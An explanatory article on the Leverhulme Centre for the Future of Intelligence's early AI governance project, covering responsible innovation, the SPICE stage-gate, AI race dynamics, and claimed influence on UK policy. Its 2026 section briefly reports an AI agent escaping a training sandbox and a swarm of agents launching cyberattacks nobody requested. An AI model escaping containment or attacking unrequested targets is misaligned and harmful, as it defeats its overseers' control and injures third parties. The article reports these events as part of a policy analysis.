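# Policy and Responsible Innovation: the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's founding project on AI governance

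## What was the project, and how did it begin?

Policy and Responsible Innovation was one of the first research projects of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a Cambridge-led centre that opened in October 2016 to study the effects of artificial intelligence. Its researchers asked how the people who build AI could work with policymakers and others to develop it responsibly, and what they could learn from the history of earlier technologies. This work is part of what is now usually called AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions, norms and company practices that shape how people develop and use AI.

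In its short description of the project, CFI saw good prospects for a "safety and benefits" culture in the AI industry, citing an open letter, written around a conference in Puerto Rico, that many leaders of industrial and academic research had signed. But it noted that efforts to build such cultures in other fields of technology, which it did not name, had produced mixed results. The project would therefore ask which lessons from those efforts apply to AI, what the prospects for regulation were, and how technologists could work with policymakers towards shared goals. It would also ask how company leaders could meet their near-term commercial duties and still attend to broader, longer-term problems. CFI planned to do this by connecting AI technologists with academics who study science and policy.

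### From Puerto Rico to Cambridge

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, held the conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers wanted AI builders from universities and companies to talk candidly with experts in economics, law and ethics, so they admitted no journalists and barred participants from repeating one another's remarks without permission. The sessions covered jobs, the timing of human-level AI, the possibility of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly outstrips people, and legal liability for autonomous systems. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity's future, was among the supporters.

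CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) followed within days, dated 11 January. It had more than 70 signatories, including all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AI Magazine printed it under the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories wanted researchers to work on making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable, and they wanted economists, lawyers and philosophers involved. They also described a "virtuous cycle" in which even small improvements to commercially used techniques are worth a lot of money, which attracts more investment in research. CFI borrowed the phrase for its project description but used it with more concern, because the project's questions about commercial pressure became more urgent as the cycle sped up.

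The letter gave fairly weak grounds for optimism about industry. Its signatories recommended research, but no company used the letter to promise changes in how it built or sold its products.

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded about £1 million ($1.5 million) for policy research to CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford, which closed in April 2024. The two would use the money to set up a joint centre, the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC). Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, supplied the funds. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) describes the award as the largest in a round of nearly $7 million that drew almost 300 applicants. Bostrom led SAIRC with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director.

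SAIRC's founders wanted to make policy for powerful AI before it existed. In a one-page summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, they argued that such AI could be dangerous in the hands of irresponsible governments, and that its unprecedented capability could be dangerous in itself. With earlier technologies of similar importance, such as nuclear fission, policy had often come after implementation, and catastrophic risks had followed. Safety strategies for AI might take decades to put in place, so work on them had to start well before anyone could build a system that surpassed people in every area.

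The early work kept to this plan. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists a paper by Bostrom on openness in AI development, a draft by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord on lessons from the atomic bomb, and a workshop at FHI on policies for responsible AI development. But Jade Leung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of SAIRC, told Kumar that her team did not yet have robust, concrete policy recommendations for the near term, because the uncertainty was too great. The passage reporting this dates from about 2018.

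CFI was a much larger undertaking. On 3 December 2015, Cambridge announced that the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, would give the new centre £10 million over ten years. CFI was one of four centres the Trust created after a competitive call, according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*. The grant's length mattered to the founders about as much as its size. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that the aim was a field in which the best researchers "can be expected to have lasting careers", and that he expected about ten postdoctoral posts to open.

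CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) records that CSER and CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities research centre, developed the proposal for CFI. CFI was separate from both. Cambridge led it, with the philosopher Huw Price as director and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Three partner universities each had a "spoke": Oxford under Bostrom, Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan, and Berkeley under Stuart Russell. Oxford took part through FHI, which was also CSER's partner in SAIRC. CFI's founders were largely people who had already met in Puerto Rico. The group photograph from there shows all five of these leaders except Ghahramani, as well as Ó hÉigeartaigh.

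They meant CFI to be different from CSER. CSER studied many dangers, including climate change, disease and war, and its work on AI concentrated on catastrophe and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). CFI would study only AI, but much more broadly, covering near-term problems such as autonomous weapons, the nature of intelligence, and the technology's benefits as well as its risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh named "responsible development of technology" among the themes in December 2015, ten months before the project opened under its own title.

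Stephen Hawking spoke at the launch of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) on 19 October 2016. According to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, Policy and Responsible Innovation was one of seven initial projects in a first phase of three years. Others dealt with autonomous weapons, trust and transparency, and the place of values in the science of intelligence. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* lists three more from CFI's website at the time: the value alignment problem (how to give AI systems goals that fit human values), kinds of intelligence, and agents and persons.

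The likeliest leader of the project is Ó hÉigeartaigh, though no source says that he led it. Each CFI project had an academic leader, according to Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. CFI's archived description of this one gives only a job title, "Associate Director (Research Strategy) | Programme Director", which Ó hÉigeartaigh holds in CFI's *Completed Projects*. Charlotte Stix, who had earlier worked on AI strategy at the European Commission, was a research associate on the project, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Charlotte Stix*. CFI lists the project as complete but gives no end date, although it says that the leaders of some other early projects finished in March 2020.

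### What responsible innovation means

The term "responsible innovation" in the project's name comes from a body of work on how societies should govern new science. CFI took its definition from *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), in which the social scientists Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten define the term as "collective stewardship of science and innovation", which people carry out now in order to look after the future.

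The definition reflects a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say how it should change. By the time the effects are clear, money and habit have made it hard to change. SAIRC's founders were thinking of this later problem when they cited nuclear fission, while Leung's difficulty in 2018 was the early lack of knowledge.

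Stilgoe and colleagues want scientists, funders and governments to keep asking questions throughout a project, though they do not claim this will remove the dilemma. The questions should cover the product's safety, but also who set the standards for judging it, why the researchers are doing the project, and who stands to gain. The framework sorts this work into four dimensions.

Anticipation means asking "what if?" early and systematically, with tools such as scenarios and horizon scanning, to prepare for several plausible futures rather than confidently forecast one. Reflexivity means that researchers and their funders examine their own assumptions and accept that other people may see the issue very differently. A laboratory might, for example, bring in a social scientist to work beside its engineers. Inclusion means hearing from the public as well as the usual interested parties, through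 citizens' juries or similar panels, while the aims of the research are still open. The last dimension, responsiveness, is the capacity to change direction in light of what is learned through the other three, which have little practical effect without it.

CFI wrote that the message of the Puerto Rico letter echoed this definition, though the likeness is partial. The signatories looked ahead and wanted several disciplines to work on the problem, but they proposed no role for the public and no point at which a developer would stop or turn back.

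### The SPICE balloon

The framework grew partly out of a British project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). This £1.6 million study investigated whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as debris from a large volcanic eruption does. Several universities took part, and a public funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), provided most of the money. A working system might have needed a pipe 20 kilometres long. The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate-change project* describes a much smaller first outdoor test, in which the engineers planned to tether a balloon at a height of one kilometre, pump water up to it at 100 kilograms an hour, and watch what the wind did.

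The test would have sprayed harmless water from a hose, so an ordinary safety review would probably have approved it quickly. But it would also have been a visible step towards deliberate control of the climate, which many people oppose on principle. EPSRC therefore set up a stage-gate, a checkpoint that the team had to pass before it could spend money on the balloon.

An independent panel judged the plans against five criteria, which Stilgoe and colleagues set out:

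1. The team had identified the risks, was managing them, and could show that they were acceptable.
2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
3. The team had a plan for communicating the nature and purpose of the project clearly.
4. The team had described possible applications and impacts, and had arranged to keep them under review.
5. The team had found ways to understand the views of the public and of interested groups.

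The panel met in June 2011. It was satisfied on the first two points, which a conventional review would cover, and asked for more work on the other three. The funders postponed the test that September, and in May 2012 the team's leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, announced that he and his colleagues had called it off.

Accounts of why the balloon trial was cancelled differ in emphasis. Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the team, blamed delay. "They've taken a very long time and we've decided we've had enough of waiting," he told Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*. But an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the team's failure to clear the gate, which required enough public consultation, was reason enough to postpone. Hunt, a Cambridge colleague and an outside consultant had also applied for a patent on some of the technology, and Cressey's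 report, *Canceled*, leads with questions about the application. None of the five criteria directly addressed ownership, although a patent helps determine who stands to gain.

The stage-gate had real force. It held up a physically harmless experiment because the team had not yet dealt with questions about purpose and public opinion. It is harder to say whether the stage-gate worked well, because the patent complicates the outcome and the wait for a decision was long enough for Hunt to give it as the team's reason for stopping. SPICE is also not an independent trial of the framework, since Stilgoe and his co-authors developed their ideas partly through working with SPICE.

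### Would it work for AI?

EPSRC could stop the balloon because it was paying for it. "It's their money," Hunt told Physics World. Research councils don't have this power over most advanced AI, because companies fund the work themselves. In the talk Kumar reports, Leung argued that private firms led the most advanced AI research and were the only prominent actors to have declared an ambition to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks. The "virtuous cycle" also gives these companies a reason to hurry. It is also less obvious where to put a gate. SPICE had one outdoor test, with a date and a place, whereas a company can improve an AI system in many small steps and release it to customers along the way.

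The literature on responsible innovation has offered less here than its general language suggests. *Implementing Responsible Innovation* (2024) found that, more than a decade after the framework appeared, much of the work still concerned individual research projects, and a good deal of the rest concerned research policy and institutions.

Stilgoe and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They write that they designed the framework for the UK's research councils and the scientists those councils fund, but they argue that it applies more generally. Their list of practical tools partly supports this claim, because it includes codes of conduct, technical standards and regulation, which don't depend on public grants but do need someone with the will and the power to apply them. That could be a government, which is why CFI asked about the prospects for regulation, or the companies themselves,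 as a "safety and benefits" culture would require. However, a company that holds back its own work may lose ground to a rival that does not, and CFI's researchers soon began to examine how talk of an AI race heightens this fear.

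## What did CFI's researchers argue about governing AI?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) addresses the fear of falling behind in AI. The two CFI researchers wrote the five-page paper in late 2017, when companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had just announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. Stephen Cave was CFI's executive director, according to CSER's *Best Paper Award* (2018). He and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that some of the competition was real, but they also worried about race rhetoric, meaning talk of AI development as a contest that one country or company must win.

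### Race rhetoric and real races

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of an actual race. Such talk can do harm even if nobody is racing, because people who think they are in a contest have less patience for slow public debate about what AI should be for. It can also provoke a real race. Whoever wins, a race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and makes conflict between rival states more likely. A company or country that won might also hold a great deal of power over everyone else.

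As alternatives, they suggested presenting AI as a shared global priority and cooperating across borders on safety as AI enters critical systems. They also wanted AI researchers to help change how people talk about AI.

A small game illustrates how talk alone could start a race. Two developers each choose whether to be careful or to rush, and the table gives one developer's payoffs. The numbers are invented and do not come from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

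| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **Developer rushes** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the developer thinks the rival will rush with probability *p*. Care is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 4 − 4*p* on average, and rushing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 3 − *p*, so care is the better choice only when *p* is below one third. A developer who puts the chance at 20% expects 3.2 from care and 2.8 from rushing. If speeches and newspaper advertisements raise that estimate to 50%, the figures become 2 and 2.5, and the developer rushes, even if the rival's plans haven't changed. The rival has heard the same speeches and can do the same calculation, so both may end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

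Rhetoric can also make second place look worse. If the payoff for being left behind falls from 0 to −4, the developer will be careful only while *p* is below one seventh.

This kind of game is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to be careful if it can rely on the other to be careful too. People who favour racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Raising the payoff for being the only one to rush from 3 to 5 is enough to turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance then no longer helps. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the prisoner's dilemma as central to the case for racing, and rejects it partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

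In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also see the contest between the United States and China as a trust dilemma. The usual argument for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They reply that, if so, racing to build it raises the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the system, and undermining liberal democracy. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a lead is worth given these risks.

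A rival's behaviour also depends on its hostility and strength. In the formal model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a rival that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits until it catches up before using a risky technology. A very hostile rival that is close behind cuts corners on safety in the hope of gaining an advantage. If race rhetoric makes states more hostile, it could lead them to take that risk.

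*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 sessions of a role-playing exercise, held over four years. In these sessions, AI races destabilised the simulated world, and international cooperation was crucial to limiting catastrophic risks. However, the designers' assumptions shape what can happen in such an exercise, so it is better evidence of how players reason under pressure than of what governments would do.

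### The objection that the race is already real

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice looks less useful if everyone is already racing. Thilo Hagendorff, in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), shared their fears about the rhetoric but wrote that an AI race had "long since established itself" in practice. If so, a careful country hands the lead to a less careful one. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in the title *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Some scholars also doubt that going slower is safer. Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether the greatest risks lie in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before anyone has artificial general intelligence (AGI). If the ambiguous period is worse, there is a case for getting through it quickly.

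Ó hÉigeartaigh answered with a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. One of his co-authors reports in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that he sees the story of a US-China race for decisive advantage as a fiction that could become self-fulfilling.

As evidence of China's aims, the article cites the country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, which does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

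This is good evidence against a Chinese state crash programme for AGI, though published plans can't rule out a secret one, and plans change. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary economic and military rivalry, which both governments acknowledge.

The article also bears on how rhetoric spreads. It recounts that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2025, Washington published a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. At a conference in Shanghai just afterward, a Chinese participant complained that this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That is a single anecdote, but it fits what the game would predict, which is that talk of a race on one side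 weakens the case for care on the other.

The race between companies is the one that certainly exists. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the race to AGI as mostly between American firms. In a paper for the Hoover Institution (2026), Niall Ferguson sees two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between the superpowers, and still argues for arms control. Accepting that a race is real therefore doesn't settle whether to speed up. The US government could even impose rules on all the American companies at once. Lawfare also points out that comparing AI to the space race assumes a finish line, which AI does not have. Without one, a lead of a few months may be worth less than the racers suppose.

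### The 2026 proposals for limits

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were themselves calling for restraint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had become convinced that AI's ability to build its own successors could grow faster than people's ability to control AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes starting with outside evaluators who have employee-like access to each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so he wanted to slow down while still accepting the premise of the race.

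On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox. The pause put OpenAI in the position of the only careful developer in the game, and Altman and Brockman wrote that it came "at a real competitive cost".

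The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions of what comes next are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures for loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and offering to work on shared measures.

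But Kaplan thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore make its models more capable through more reinforcement learning while holding its loss steady.

These limits would work rather like the stage-gate that delayed the SPICE balloon, except that EPSRC could enforce its stage-gate by withholding money. According to Constantin, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. An agreement can prevent a race only if each company believes the others will keep to it, and they have little reason to believe that if nobody checks. Amodei's embedded evaluators address this problem more directly than a better measure would.

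### Near-term and long-term concerns

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote a second short paper together, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, for Nature Machine Intelligence in 2019. By then, people who worried about AI had largely divided into those who worked on problems that existing systems already caused, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, and those who worked on what much more powerful systems might do. According to the summary in the University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that neither research planning nor policy should treat the two perspectives separately.

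Part of the case for addressing current and future AI problems together is that the same work often helps with both. A method for finding out why a model made a decision can help someone who was refused a loan, and it can also help engineers check whether a far more capable system is deceiving them. The other part is that if a government gives inspectors the power to examine a company's hiring software, it also gains trained staff and legal precedents that it can use on more dangerous systems later. This fits Collingridge's dilemma, since rules are easiest to shape while the technology is young.

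The overlap has limits. Compensating people an algorithm wrongly denied benefits does nothing to keep a superintelligent system under control, and a regulator with a fixed budget still has to choose between the two goals.

Many critics believe that regulators and funders already give too much weight to long-term AI risks. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, draws attention away from present suffering while governments draft rules for hypothetical systems. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) notes that Open Philanthropy had put $336 million into AI safety, and objects that superintelligence has come to seem more urgent than democratic governance or corporate accountability.

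Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of this charge. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, drew attention to its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how worried they were about different harms. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

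The result is strong evidence that ordinary readers can hold both worries at once. But AlgorithmWatch is complaining about how ministers spend their time and foundations spend their money, which the survey did not measure. A few headlines in a survey also influence people much less than years of news coverage.

In another version of the charge, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) argues that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it. There is some support for this close to CFI's own circle. Transformer reports that belief in imminent AGI, and in a lasting advantage for whoever gets it first, helped to shape American policy towards China. It names Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at FHI, among the people behind the October 2022 export controls on advanced chips. Warnings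 about powerful AI can therefore feed the race rhetoric that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to calm, even if those giving them want caution.

### Principles and the tensions between them

By 2019, companies, governments and professional bodies had produced many lists of ethical principles for AI. The lists largely agreed that AI should be fair, respect privacy and serve the common good. In *The role and limits of principles in AI ethics*, Jess Whittlestone, Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova and Cave argued that this agreement settled less than it seemed to, because people can endorse "fairness" while meaning different things by it, and principles that seem compatible in the abstract conflict in actual decisions. Doctors had already faced this problem in medical ethics, where they had well-known general principles but still needed to work through cases to learn how to apply them.

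Whittlestone and her colleagues therefore wanted people to state the conflicts openly, and they named four:

- Using data to make services better and more efficient can conflict with people's privacy and autonomy.
- More accurate algorithmic decisions can conflict with fair and equal treatment.
- Services tailored to each individual can weaken solidarity and shared citizenship.
- Automation that makes life more convenient can take away activities that give people dignity and fulfilment.

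A case from American courts shows how accuracy can conflict with equal treatment. Courts used a program called COMPAS to score how likely defendants were to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

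Both could be right. Suppose a program assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, and flags 500 people in group A and 100 in group B. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, as do 20% of those it does not flag, so a flag indicates the same risk in either group. But the program flags 200 of the 600 people in group A who never reoffend, or one in three. In group B, it flags only 40 of the 760 who never reoffend, or about one in twenty. A court could bring these rates closer together by setting a different threshold for each group, but it would then treat some people with the same estimated risk differently.

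A principle that AI should be fair doesn't settle which of these outcomes to choose, because each side can call its own preference fair. The court has to decide which mistake matters more and ask whether arrest records measure reoffending or partly measure where police patrol.

The same researchers and their colleague Kanta Dihal developed this approach in a longer report for the Nuffield Foundation, *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence*, which later informed the work of the Ada Lovelace Institute. The report set out three main tasks for research: to clarify ambiguous concepts such as fairness, to identify and resolve tensions, and to gather better evidence on what the technology can do and what different parts of the public think of it.

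They also distinguished true dilemmas, where any choice gives up something of value, from dilemmas that exist only because of present technology or resources, and from false dilemmas, where a better option exists. In the court's case, the mathematical conflict will remain as long as the recorded rates differ. But if the court used the scores to decide who should get help with housing or addiction, instead of whom to detain, wrongly flagging someone would do far less harm.

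The approach is more useful to someone facing a decision than another list of values would be, but naming a tension does not determine who has the authority to resolve it. A company could candidly describe a trade-off between its users' privacy and a better product, then resolve it in its own favour. The roadmap's call for evidence about public views helps, and it resembles the "inclusion" in Stilgoe's framework, but a company can survey the public and ignore the results.

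### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

FHI and CSER, the partners in SAIRC, also worked together on a much larger report about deliberate misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out in February 2018, a year after a workshop in Oxford. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER led a group of 26 authors from 14 institutions, including OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and the Center for a New American Security (a defence think tank). CFI had planned a similar mix of participants for its own project.

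Brundage, Avin and their co-authors looked about five years ahead and covered three kinds of threat. Digital attacks include hacking and fraud that AI makes cheaper. Physical attacks could involve drones or other autonomous machines. Political threats include surveillance and targeted disinformation. In each area they expected AI to let more people carry out familiar attacks, make some new attacks possible, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace.

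They made four general recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take the possible misuse of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and warn the relevant people when they foresee harm. The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of such problems, especially computer security, where researchers commonly tell the manufacturer about a flaw before they publish it. And a wider range of people should join the discussion.

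The most contentious idea was that AI researchers might sometimes hold back their results. Open publication lets other scientists check a claim and build defences against an attack, but it also gives attackers the same information. Secrecy could also do harm by leaving powerful methods in the hands of a few companies. The co-authors left the question open and proposed that researchers explore several options between full publication and none, such as assessing a paper's risks before publication.

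*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) deliberately excludes accidents. It also excludes the danger that competition would lead well-intentioned developers to neglect safety, which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh addressed in a paper that same month. The boundary between malicious use and accidents is harder to draw now. In the 2026 incident that helped change Amodei's mind about the pace of AI, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The 2018 report covers that kind of harm, but no malicious user was behind it.

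## Did the work influence governments and companies?

The University of Cambridge made the fullest case for CFI's influence in a 2021 impact case study, in which it credited CFI's "research and lobbying activity" with new measures by governments, policymakers and AI businesses around the world. UK universities write impact case studies for a national funding assessment, to describe the effects of their research outside academia.

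That assessment is the Research Excellence Framework, in which the UK's four higher education funding bodies use expert review to judge university research (RAND Europe, 2023). Better results bring a university more public money, so Cambridge had an incentive to present CFI's influence as strongly as it could. It also chose whom to quote, and had no reason to include an official who had found CFI's advice unhelpful. The funding bodies don't publish grades for individual case studies, so outsiders can't tell how the reviewers judged this one.

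Cambridge listed twelve pieces of supporting evidence, some of which are public and can be checked. But the case study covers CFI as a whole, including its work on animal intelligence and on racial bias in ideas about AI, and does not mention Policy and Responsible Innovation. Cambridge submitted it under philosophy and covered CSER in a separate one.

### Evidence to Parliament

The earliest claim of influence concerns a House of Commons Science and Technology Committee inquiry that finished before CFI opened. Price submitted *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* as evidence in April 2016, writing "in a personal capacity" and describing CFI as a centre still "to be based in Cambridge". The committee agreed its report on 13 September and published it on 12 October, a week before CFI's launch. CFI's research therefore could not have influenced the committee, although Price may well have.

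Cambridge wrote that the committee had agreed with Price's suggestion of a governance body, and cited paragraph 65 of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). In that paragraph, however, the committee credited two other proposals. One came from FHI, CSER and two partner organisations, and the other from Nesta, an innovation foundation. It cited Price in a footnote about general AI. The proposals had a good deal in common:

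| Who proposed it | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Price | A standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, to monitor and advise on the long-term future of AI |
| FHI, CSER and partners | A commission like Baroness Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s |
| Nesta | A Machine Intelligence Commission, with powers like those of the former Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution |
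| The committee | A standing commission at the Alan Turing Institute, to examine the social, ethical and legal implications of AI |

The committee's commission would have been permanent, like the body Price proposed, whereas Warnock's inquiry was temporary. But the committee left out what mattered most to Price, an explicit focus on long-term issues. He feared that short-term concerns would otherwise always push them aside. The committee's commission would have covered recent developments as well as potential ones.

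The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had plenty of other advice. It received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses, including FHI's Owen Cotton-Barratt, who appears in its *Oral evidence* (2016). The Oxford Martin School (2016) announced that its researchers had also contributed to the committee's report.

CFI itself gave evidence to the next inquiry, by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. According to *Lords AI committee written evidence*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cave wrote most of CFI's submission, with help from staff at both Cambridge centres. CSER's Simon Beard sent a separate submission, with help from Ó hÉigeartaigh and from Martina Kunz of CFI. Because staff from both centres worked on both submissions, it would be hard to credit any resulting idea to one centre.

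Cambridge claims that CFI's submission made the case for a new governance body. Its reference is confusing because it gives pages 173–4 alongside the title of the committee's 2018 report. If the page numbers refer to the report, those pages are in an appendix about the committee's visit to Cambridge on 16 November 2017 and contain no written evidence. The visit does show that the peers were interested in hearing from people there.

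They did not adopt the more dramatic concerns of CFI's sister institutes. *AI in the UK* (2018), the report of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, mentions superintelligent machines but concludes that AI's real opportunities and risks are "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". This was closer to the view of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Its submission, *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords* (Wallace, 2017), argued that there was little or no evidence for fears of human extinction. Martin Rees, a peer who had co-founded CSER with Price, nevertheless called the committee's report "timely and balanced" when the Lords debated it in November 2018.

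Other parts of the report show clearer signs of Cambridge and Oxford research. The peers cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* on how AI could automate fraudulent emails personalised to each victim. They also urged researchers to consider how others might misuse their work, and recommended that funders require applicants to show they had done so. Their advice to researchers closely resembles a recommendation Brundage, Avin and their co-authors had made a few weeks earlier. The peers may have got the idea elsewhere, and in any case the credit would go mainly to FHI and CSER. Cambridge didn't list the paper among CFI's research.

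Other universities also took credit for the Lords report. Rutland, in *UK can 'lead way on ethical AI'*, announced that the committee had cited two Imperial College professors and the college itself. Witnesses can be just as hard to assign to one institution. When Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, introduced himself to a committee of the UK Parliament, he named posts at the University of the West of England and York as well as an associate fellowship at CFI.

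### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

CFI's strongest claim to have influenced the British government concerns the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an advisory body the government set up in 2018. Cora Govett, the official whose team worked on creating it, wrote that CFI, "and Stephen Cave especially", gave critical help in establishing the need for it. She added that Cave heavily shaped its early work programme. He and his colleagues joined several roundtables and contributed to a discussion paper on "targeting", the use of personal data to decide what people see online.

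Govett's statement is much better evidence than a list of meetings, because she was in a position to know and described particular tasks. But she wrote it for Cambridge's submission and did not compare Cave's help with anyone else's. She also praised his advice in general, without tying any of it to a particular piece of research.

Cambridge was inconsistent about how much credit CFI deserved. In the detailed part of the case study, it wrote that CFI was "partly responsible" for the inclusion of AI governance in the CDEI's remit, and was one of many organisations lobbying for such a body. In the summary, it wrote that CFI's research "has led to" that inclusion. The university's public web page repeats the stronger claim and leaves out the other lobbyists.

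Some of the CDEI's origins are older than CFI. By the time of its 2016 report, the Commons committee had persuaded the government to create a Council of Data Ethics at the Alan Turing Institute. The government replied to the committee's call for an AI commission on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The next day, the leaders of the Royal Society's joint data governance project with the British Academy said they were pleased that ministers would draw on expertise to set principles for AI (Royal Society, 2017). Data ethics was on the government's agenda without CFI's help, so it is more believable that CFI helped to add AI to the CDEI's remit than that it brought the body into existence.

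In February 2024 the government announced that it was renaming the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, saying the new name reflected the body's mission more accurately (*The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*). Ian Murray, a technology minister, later confirmed that the remit had stayed the same (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2025).

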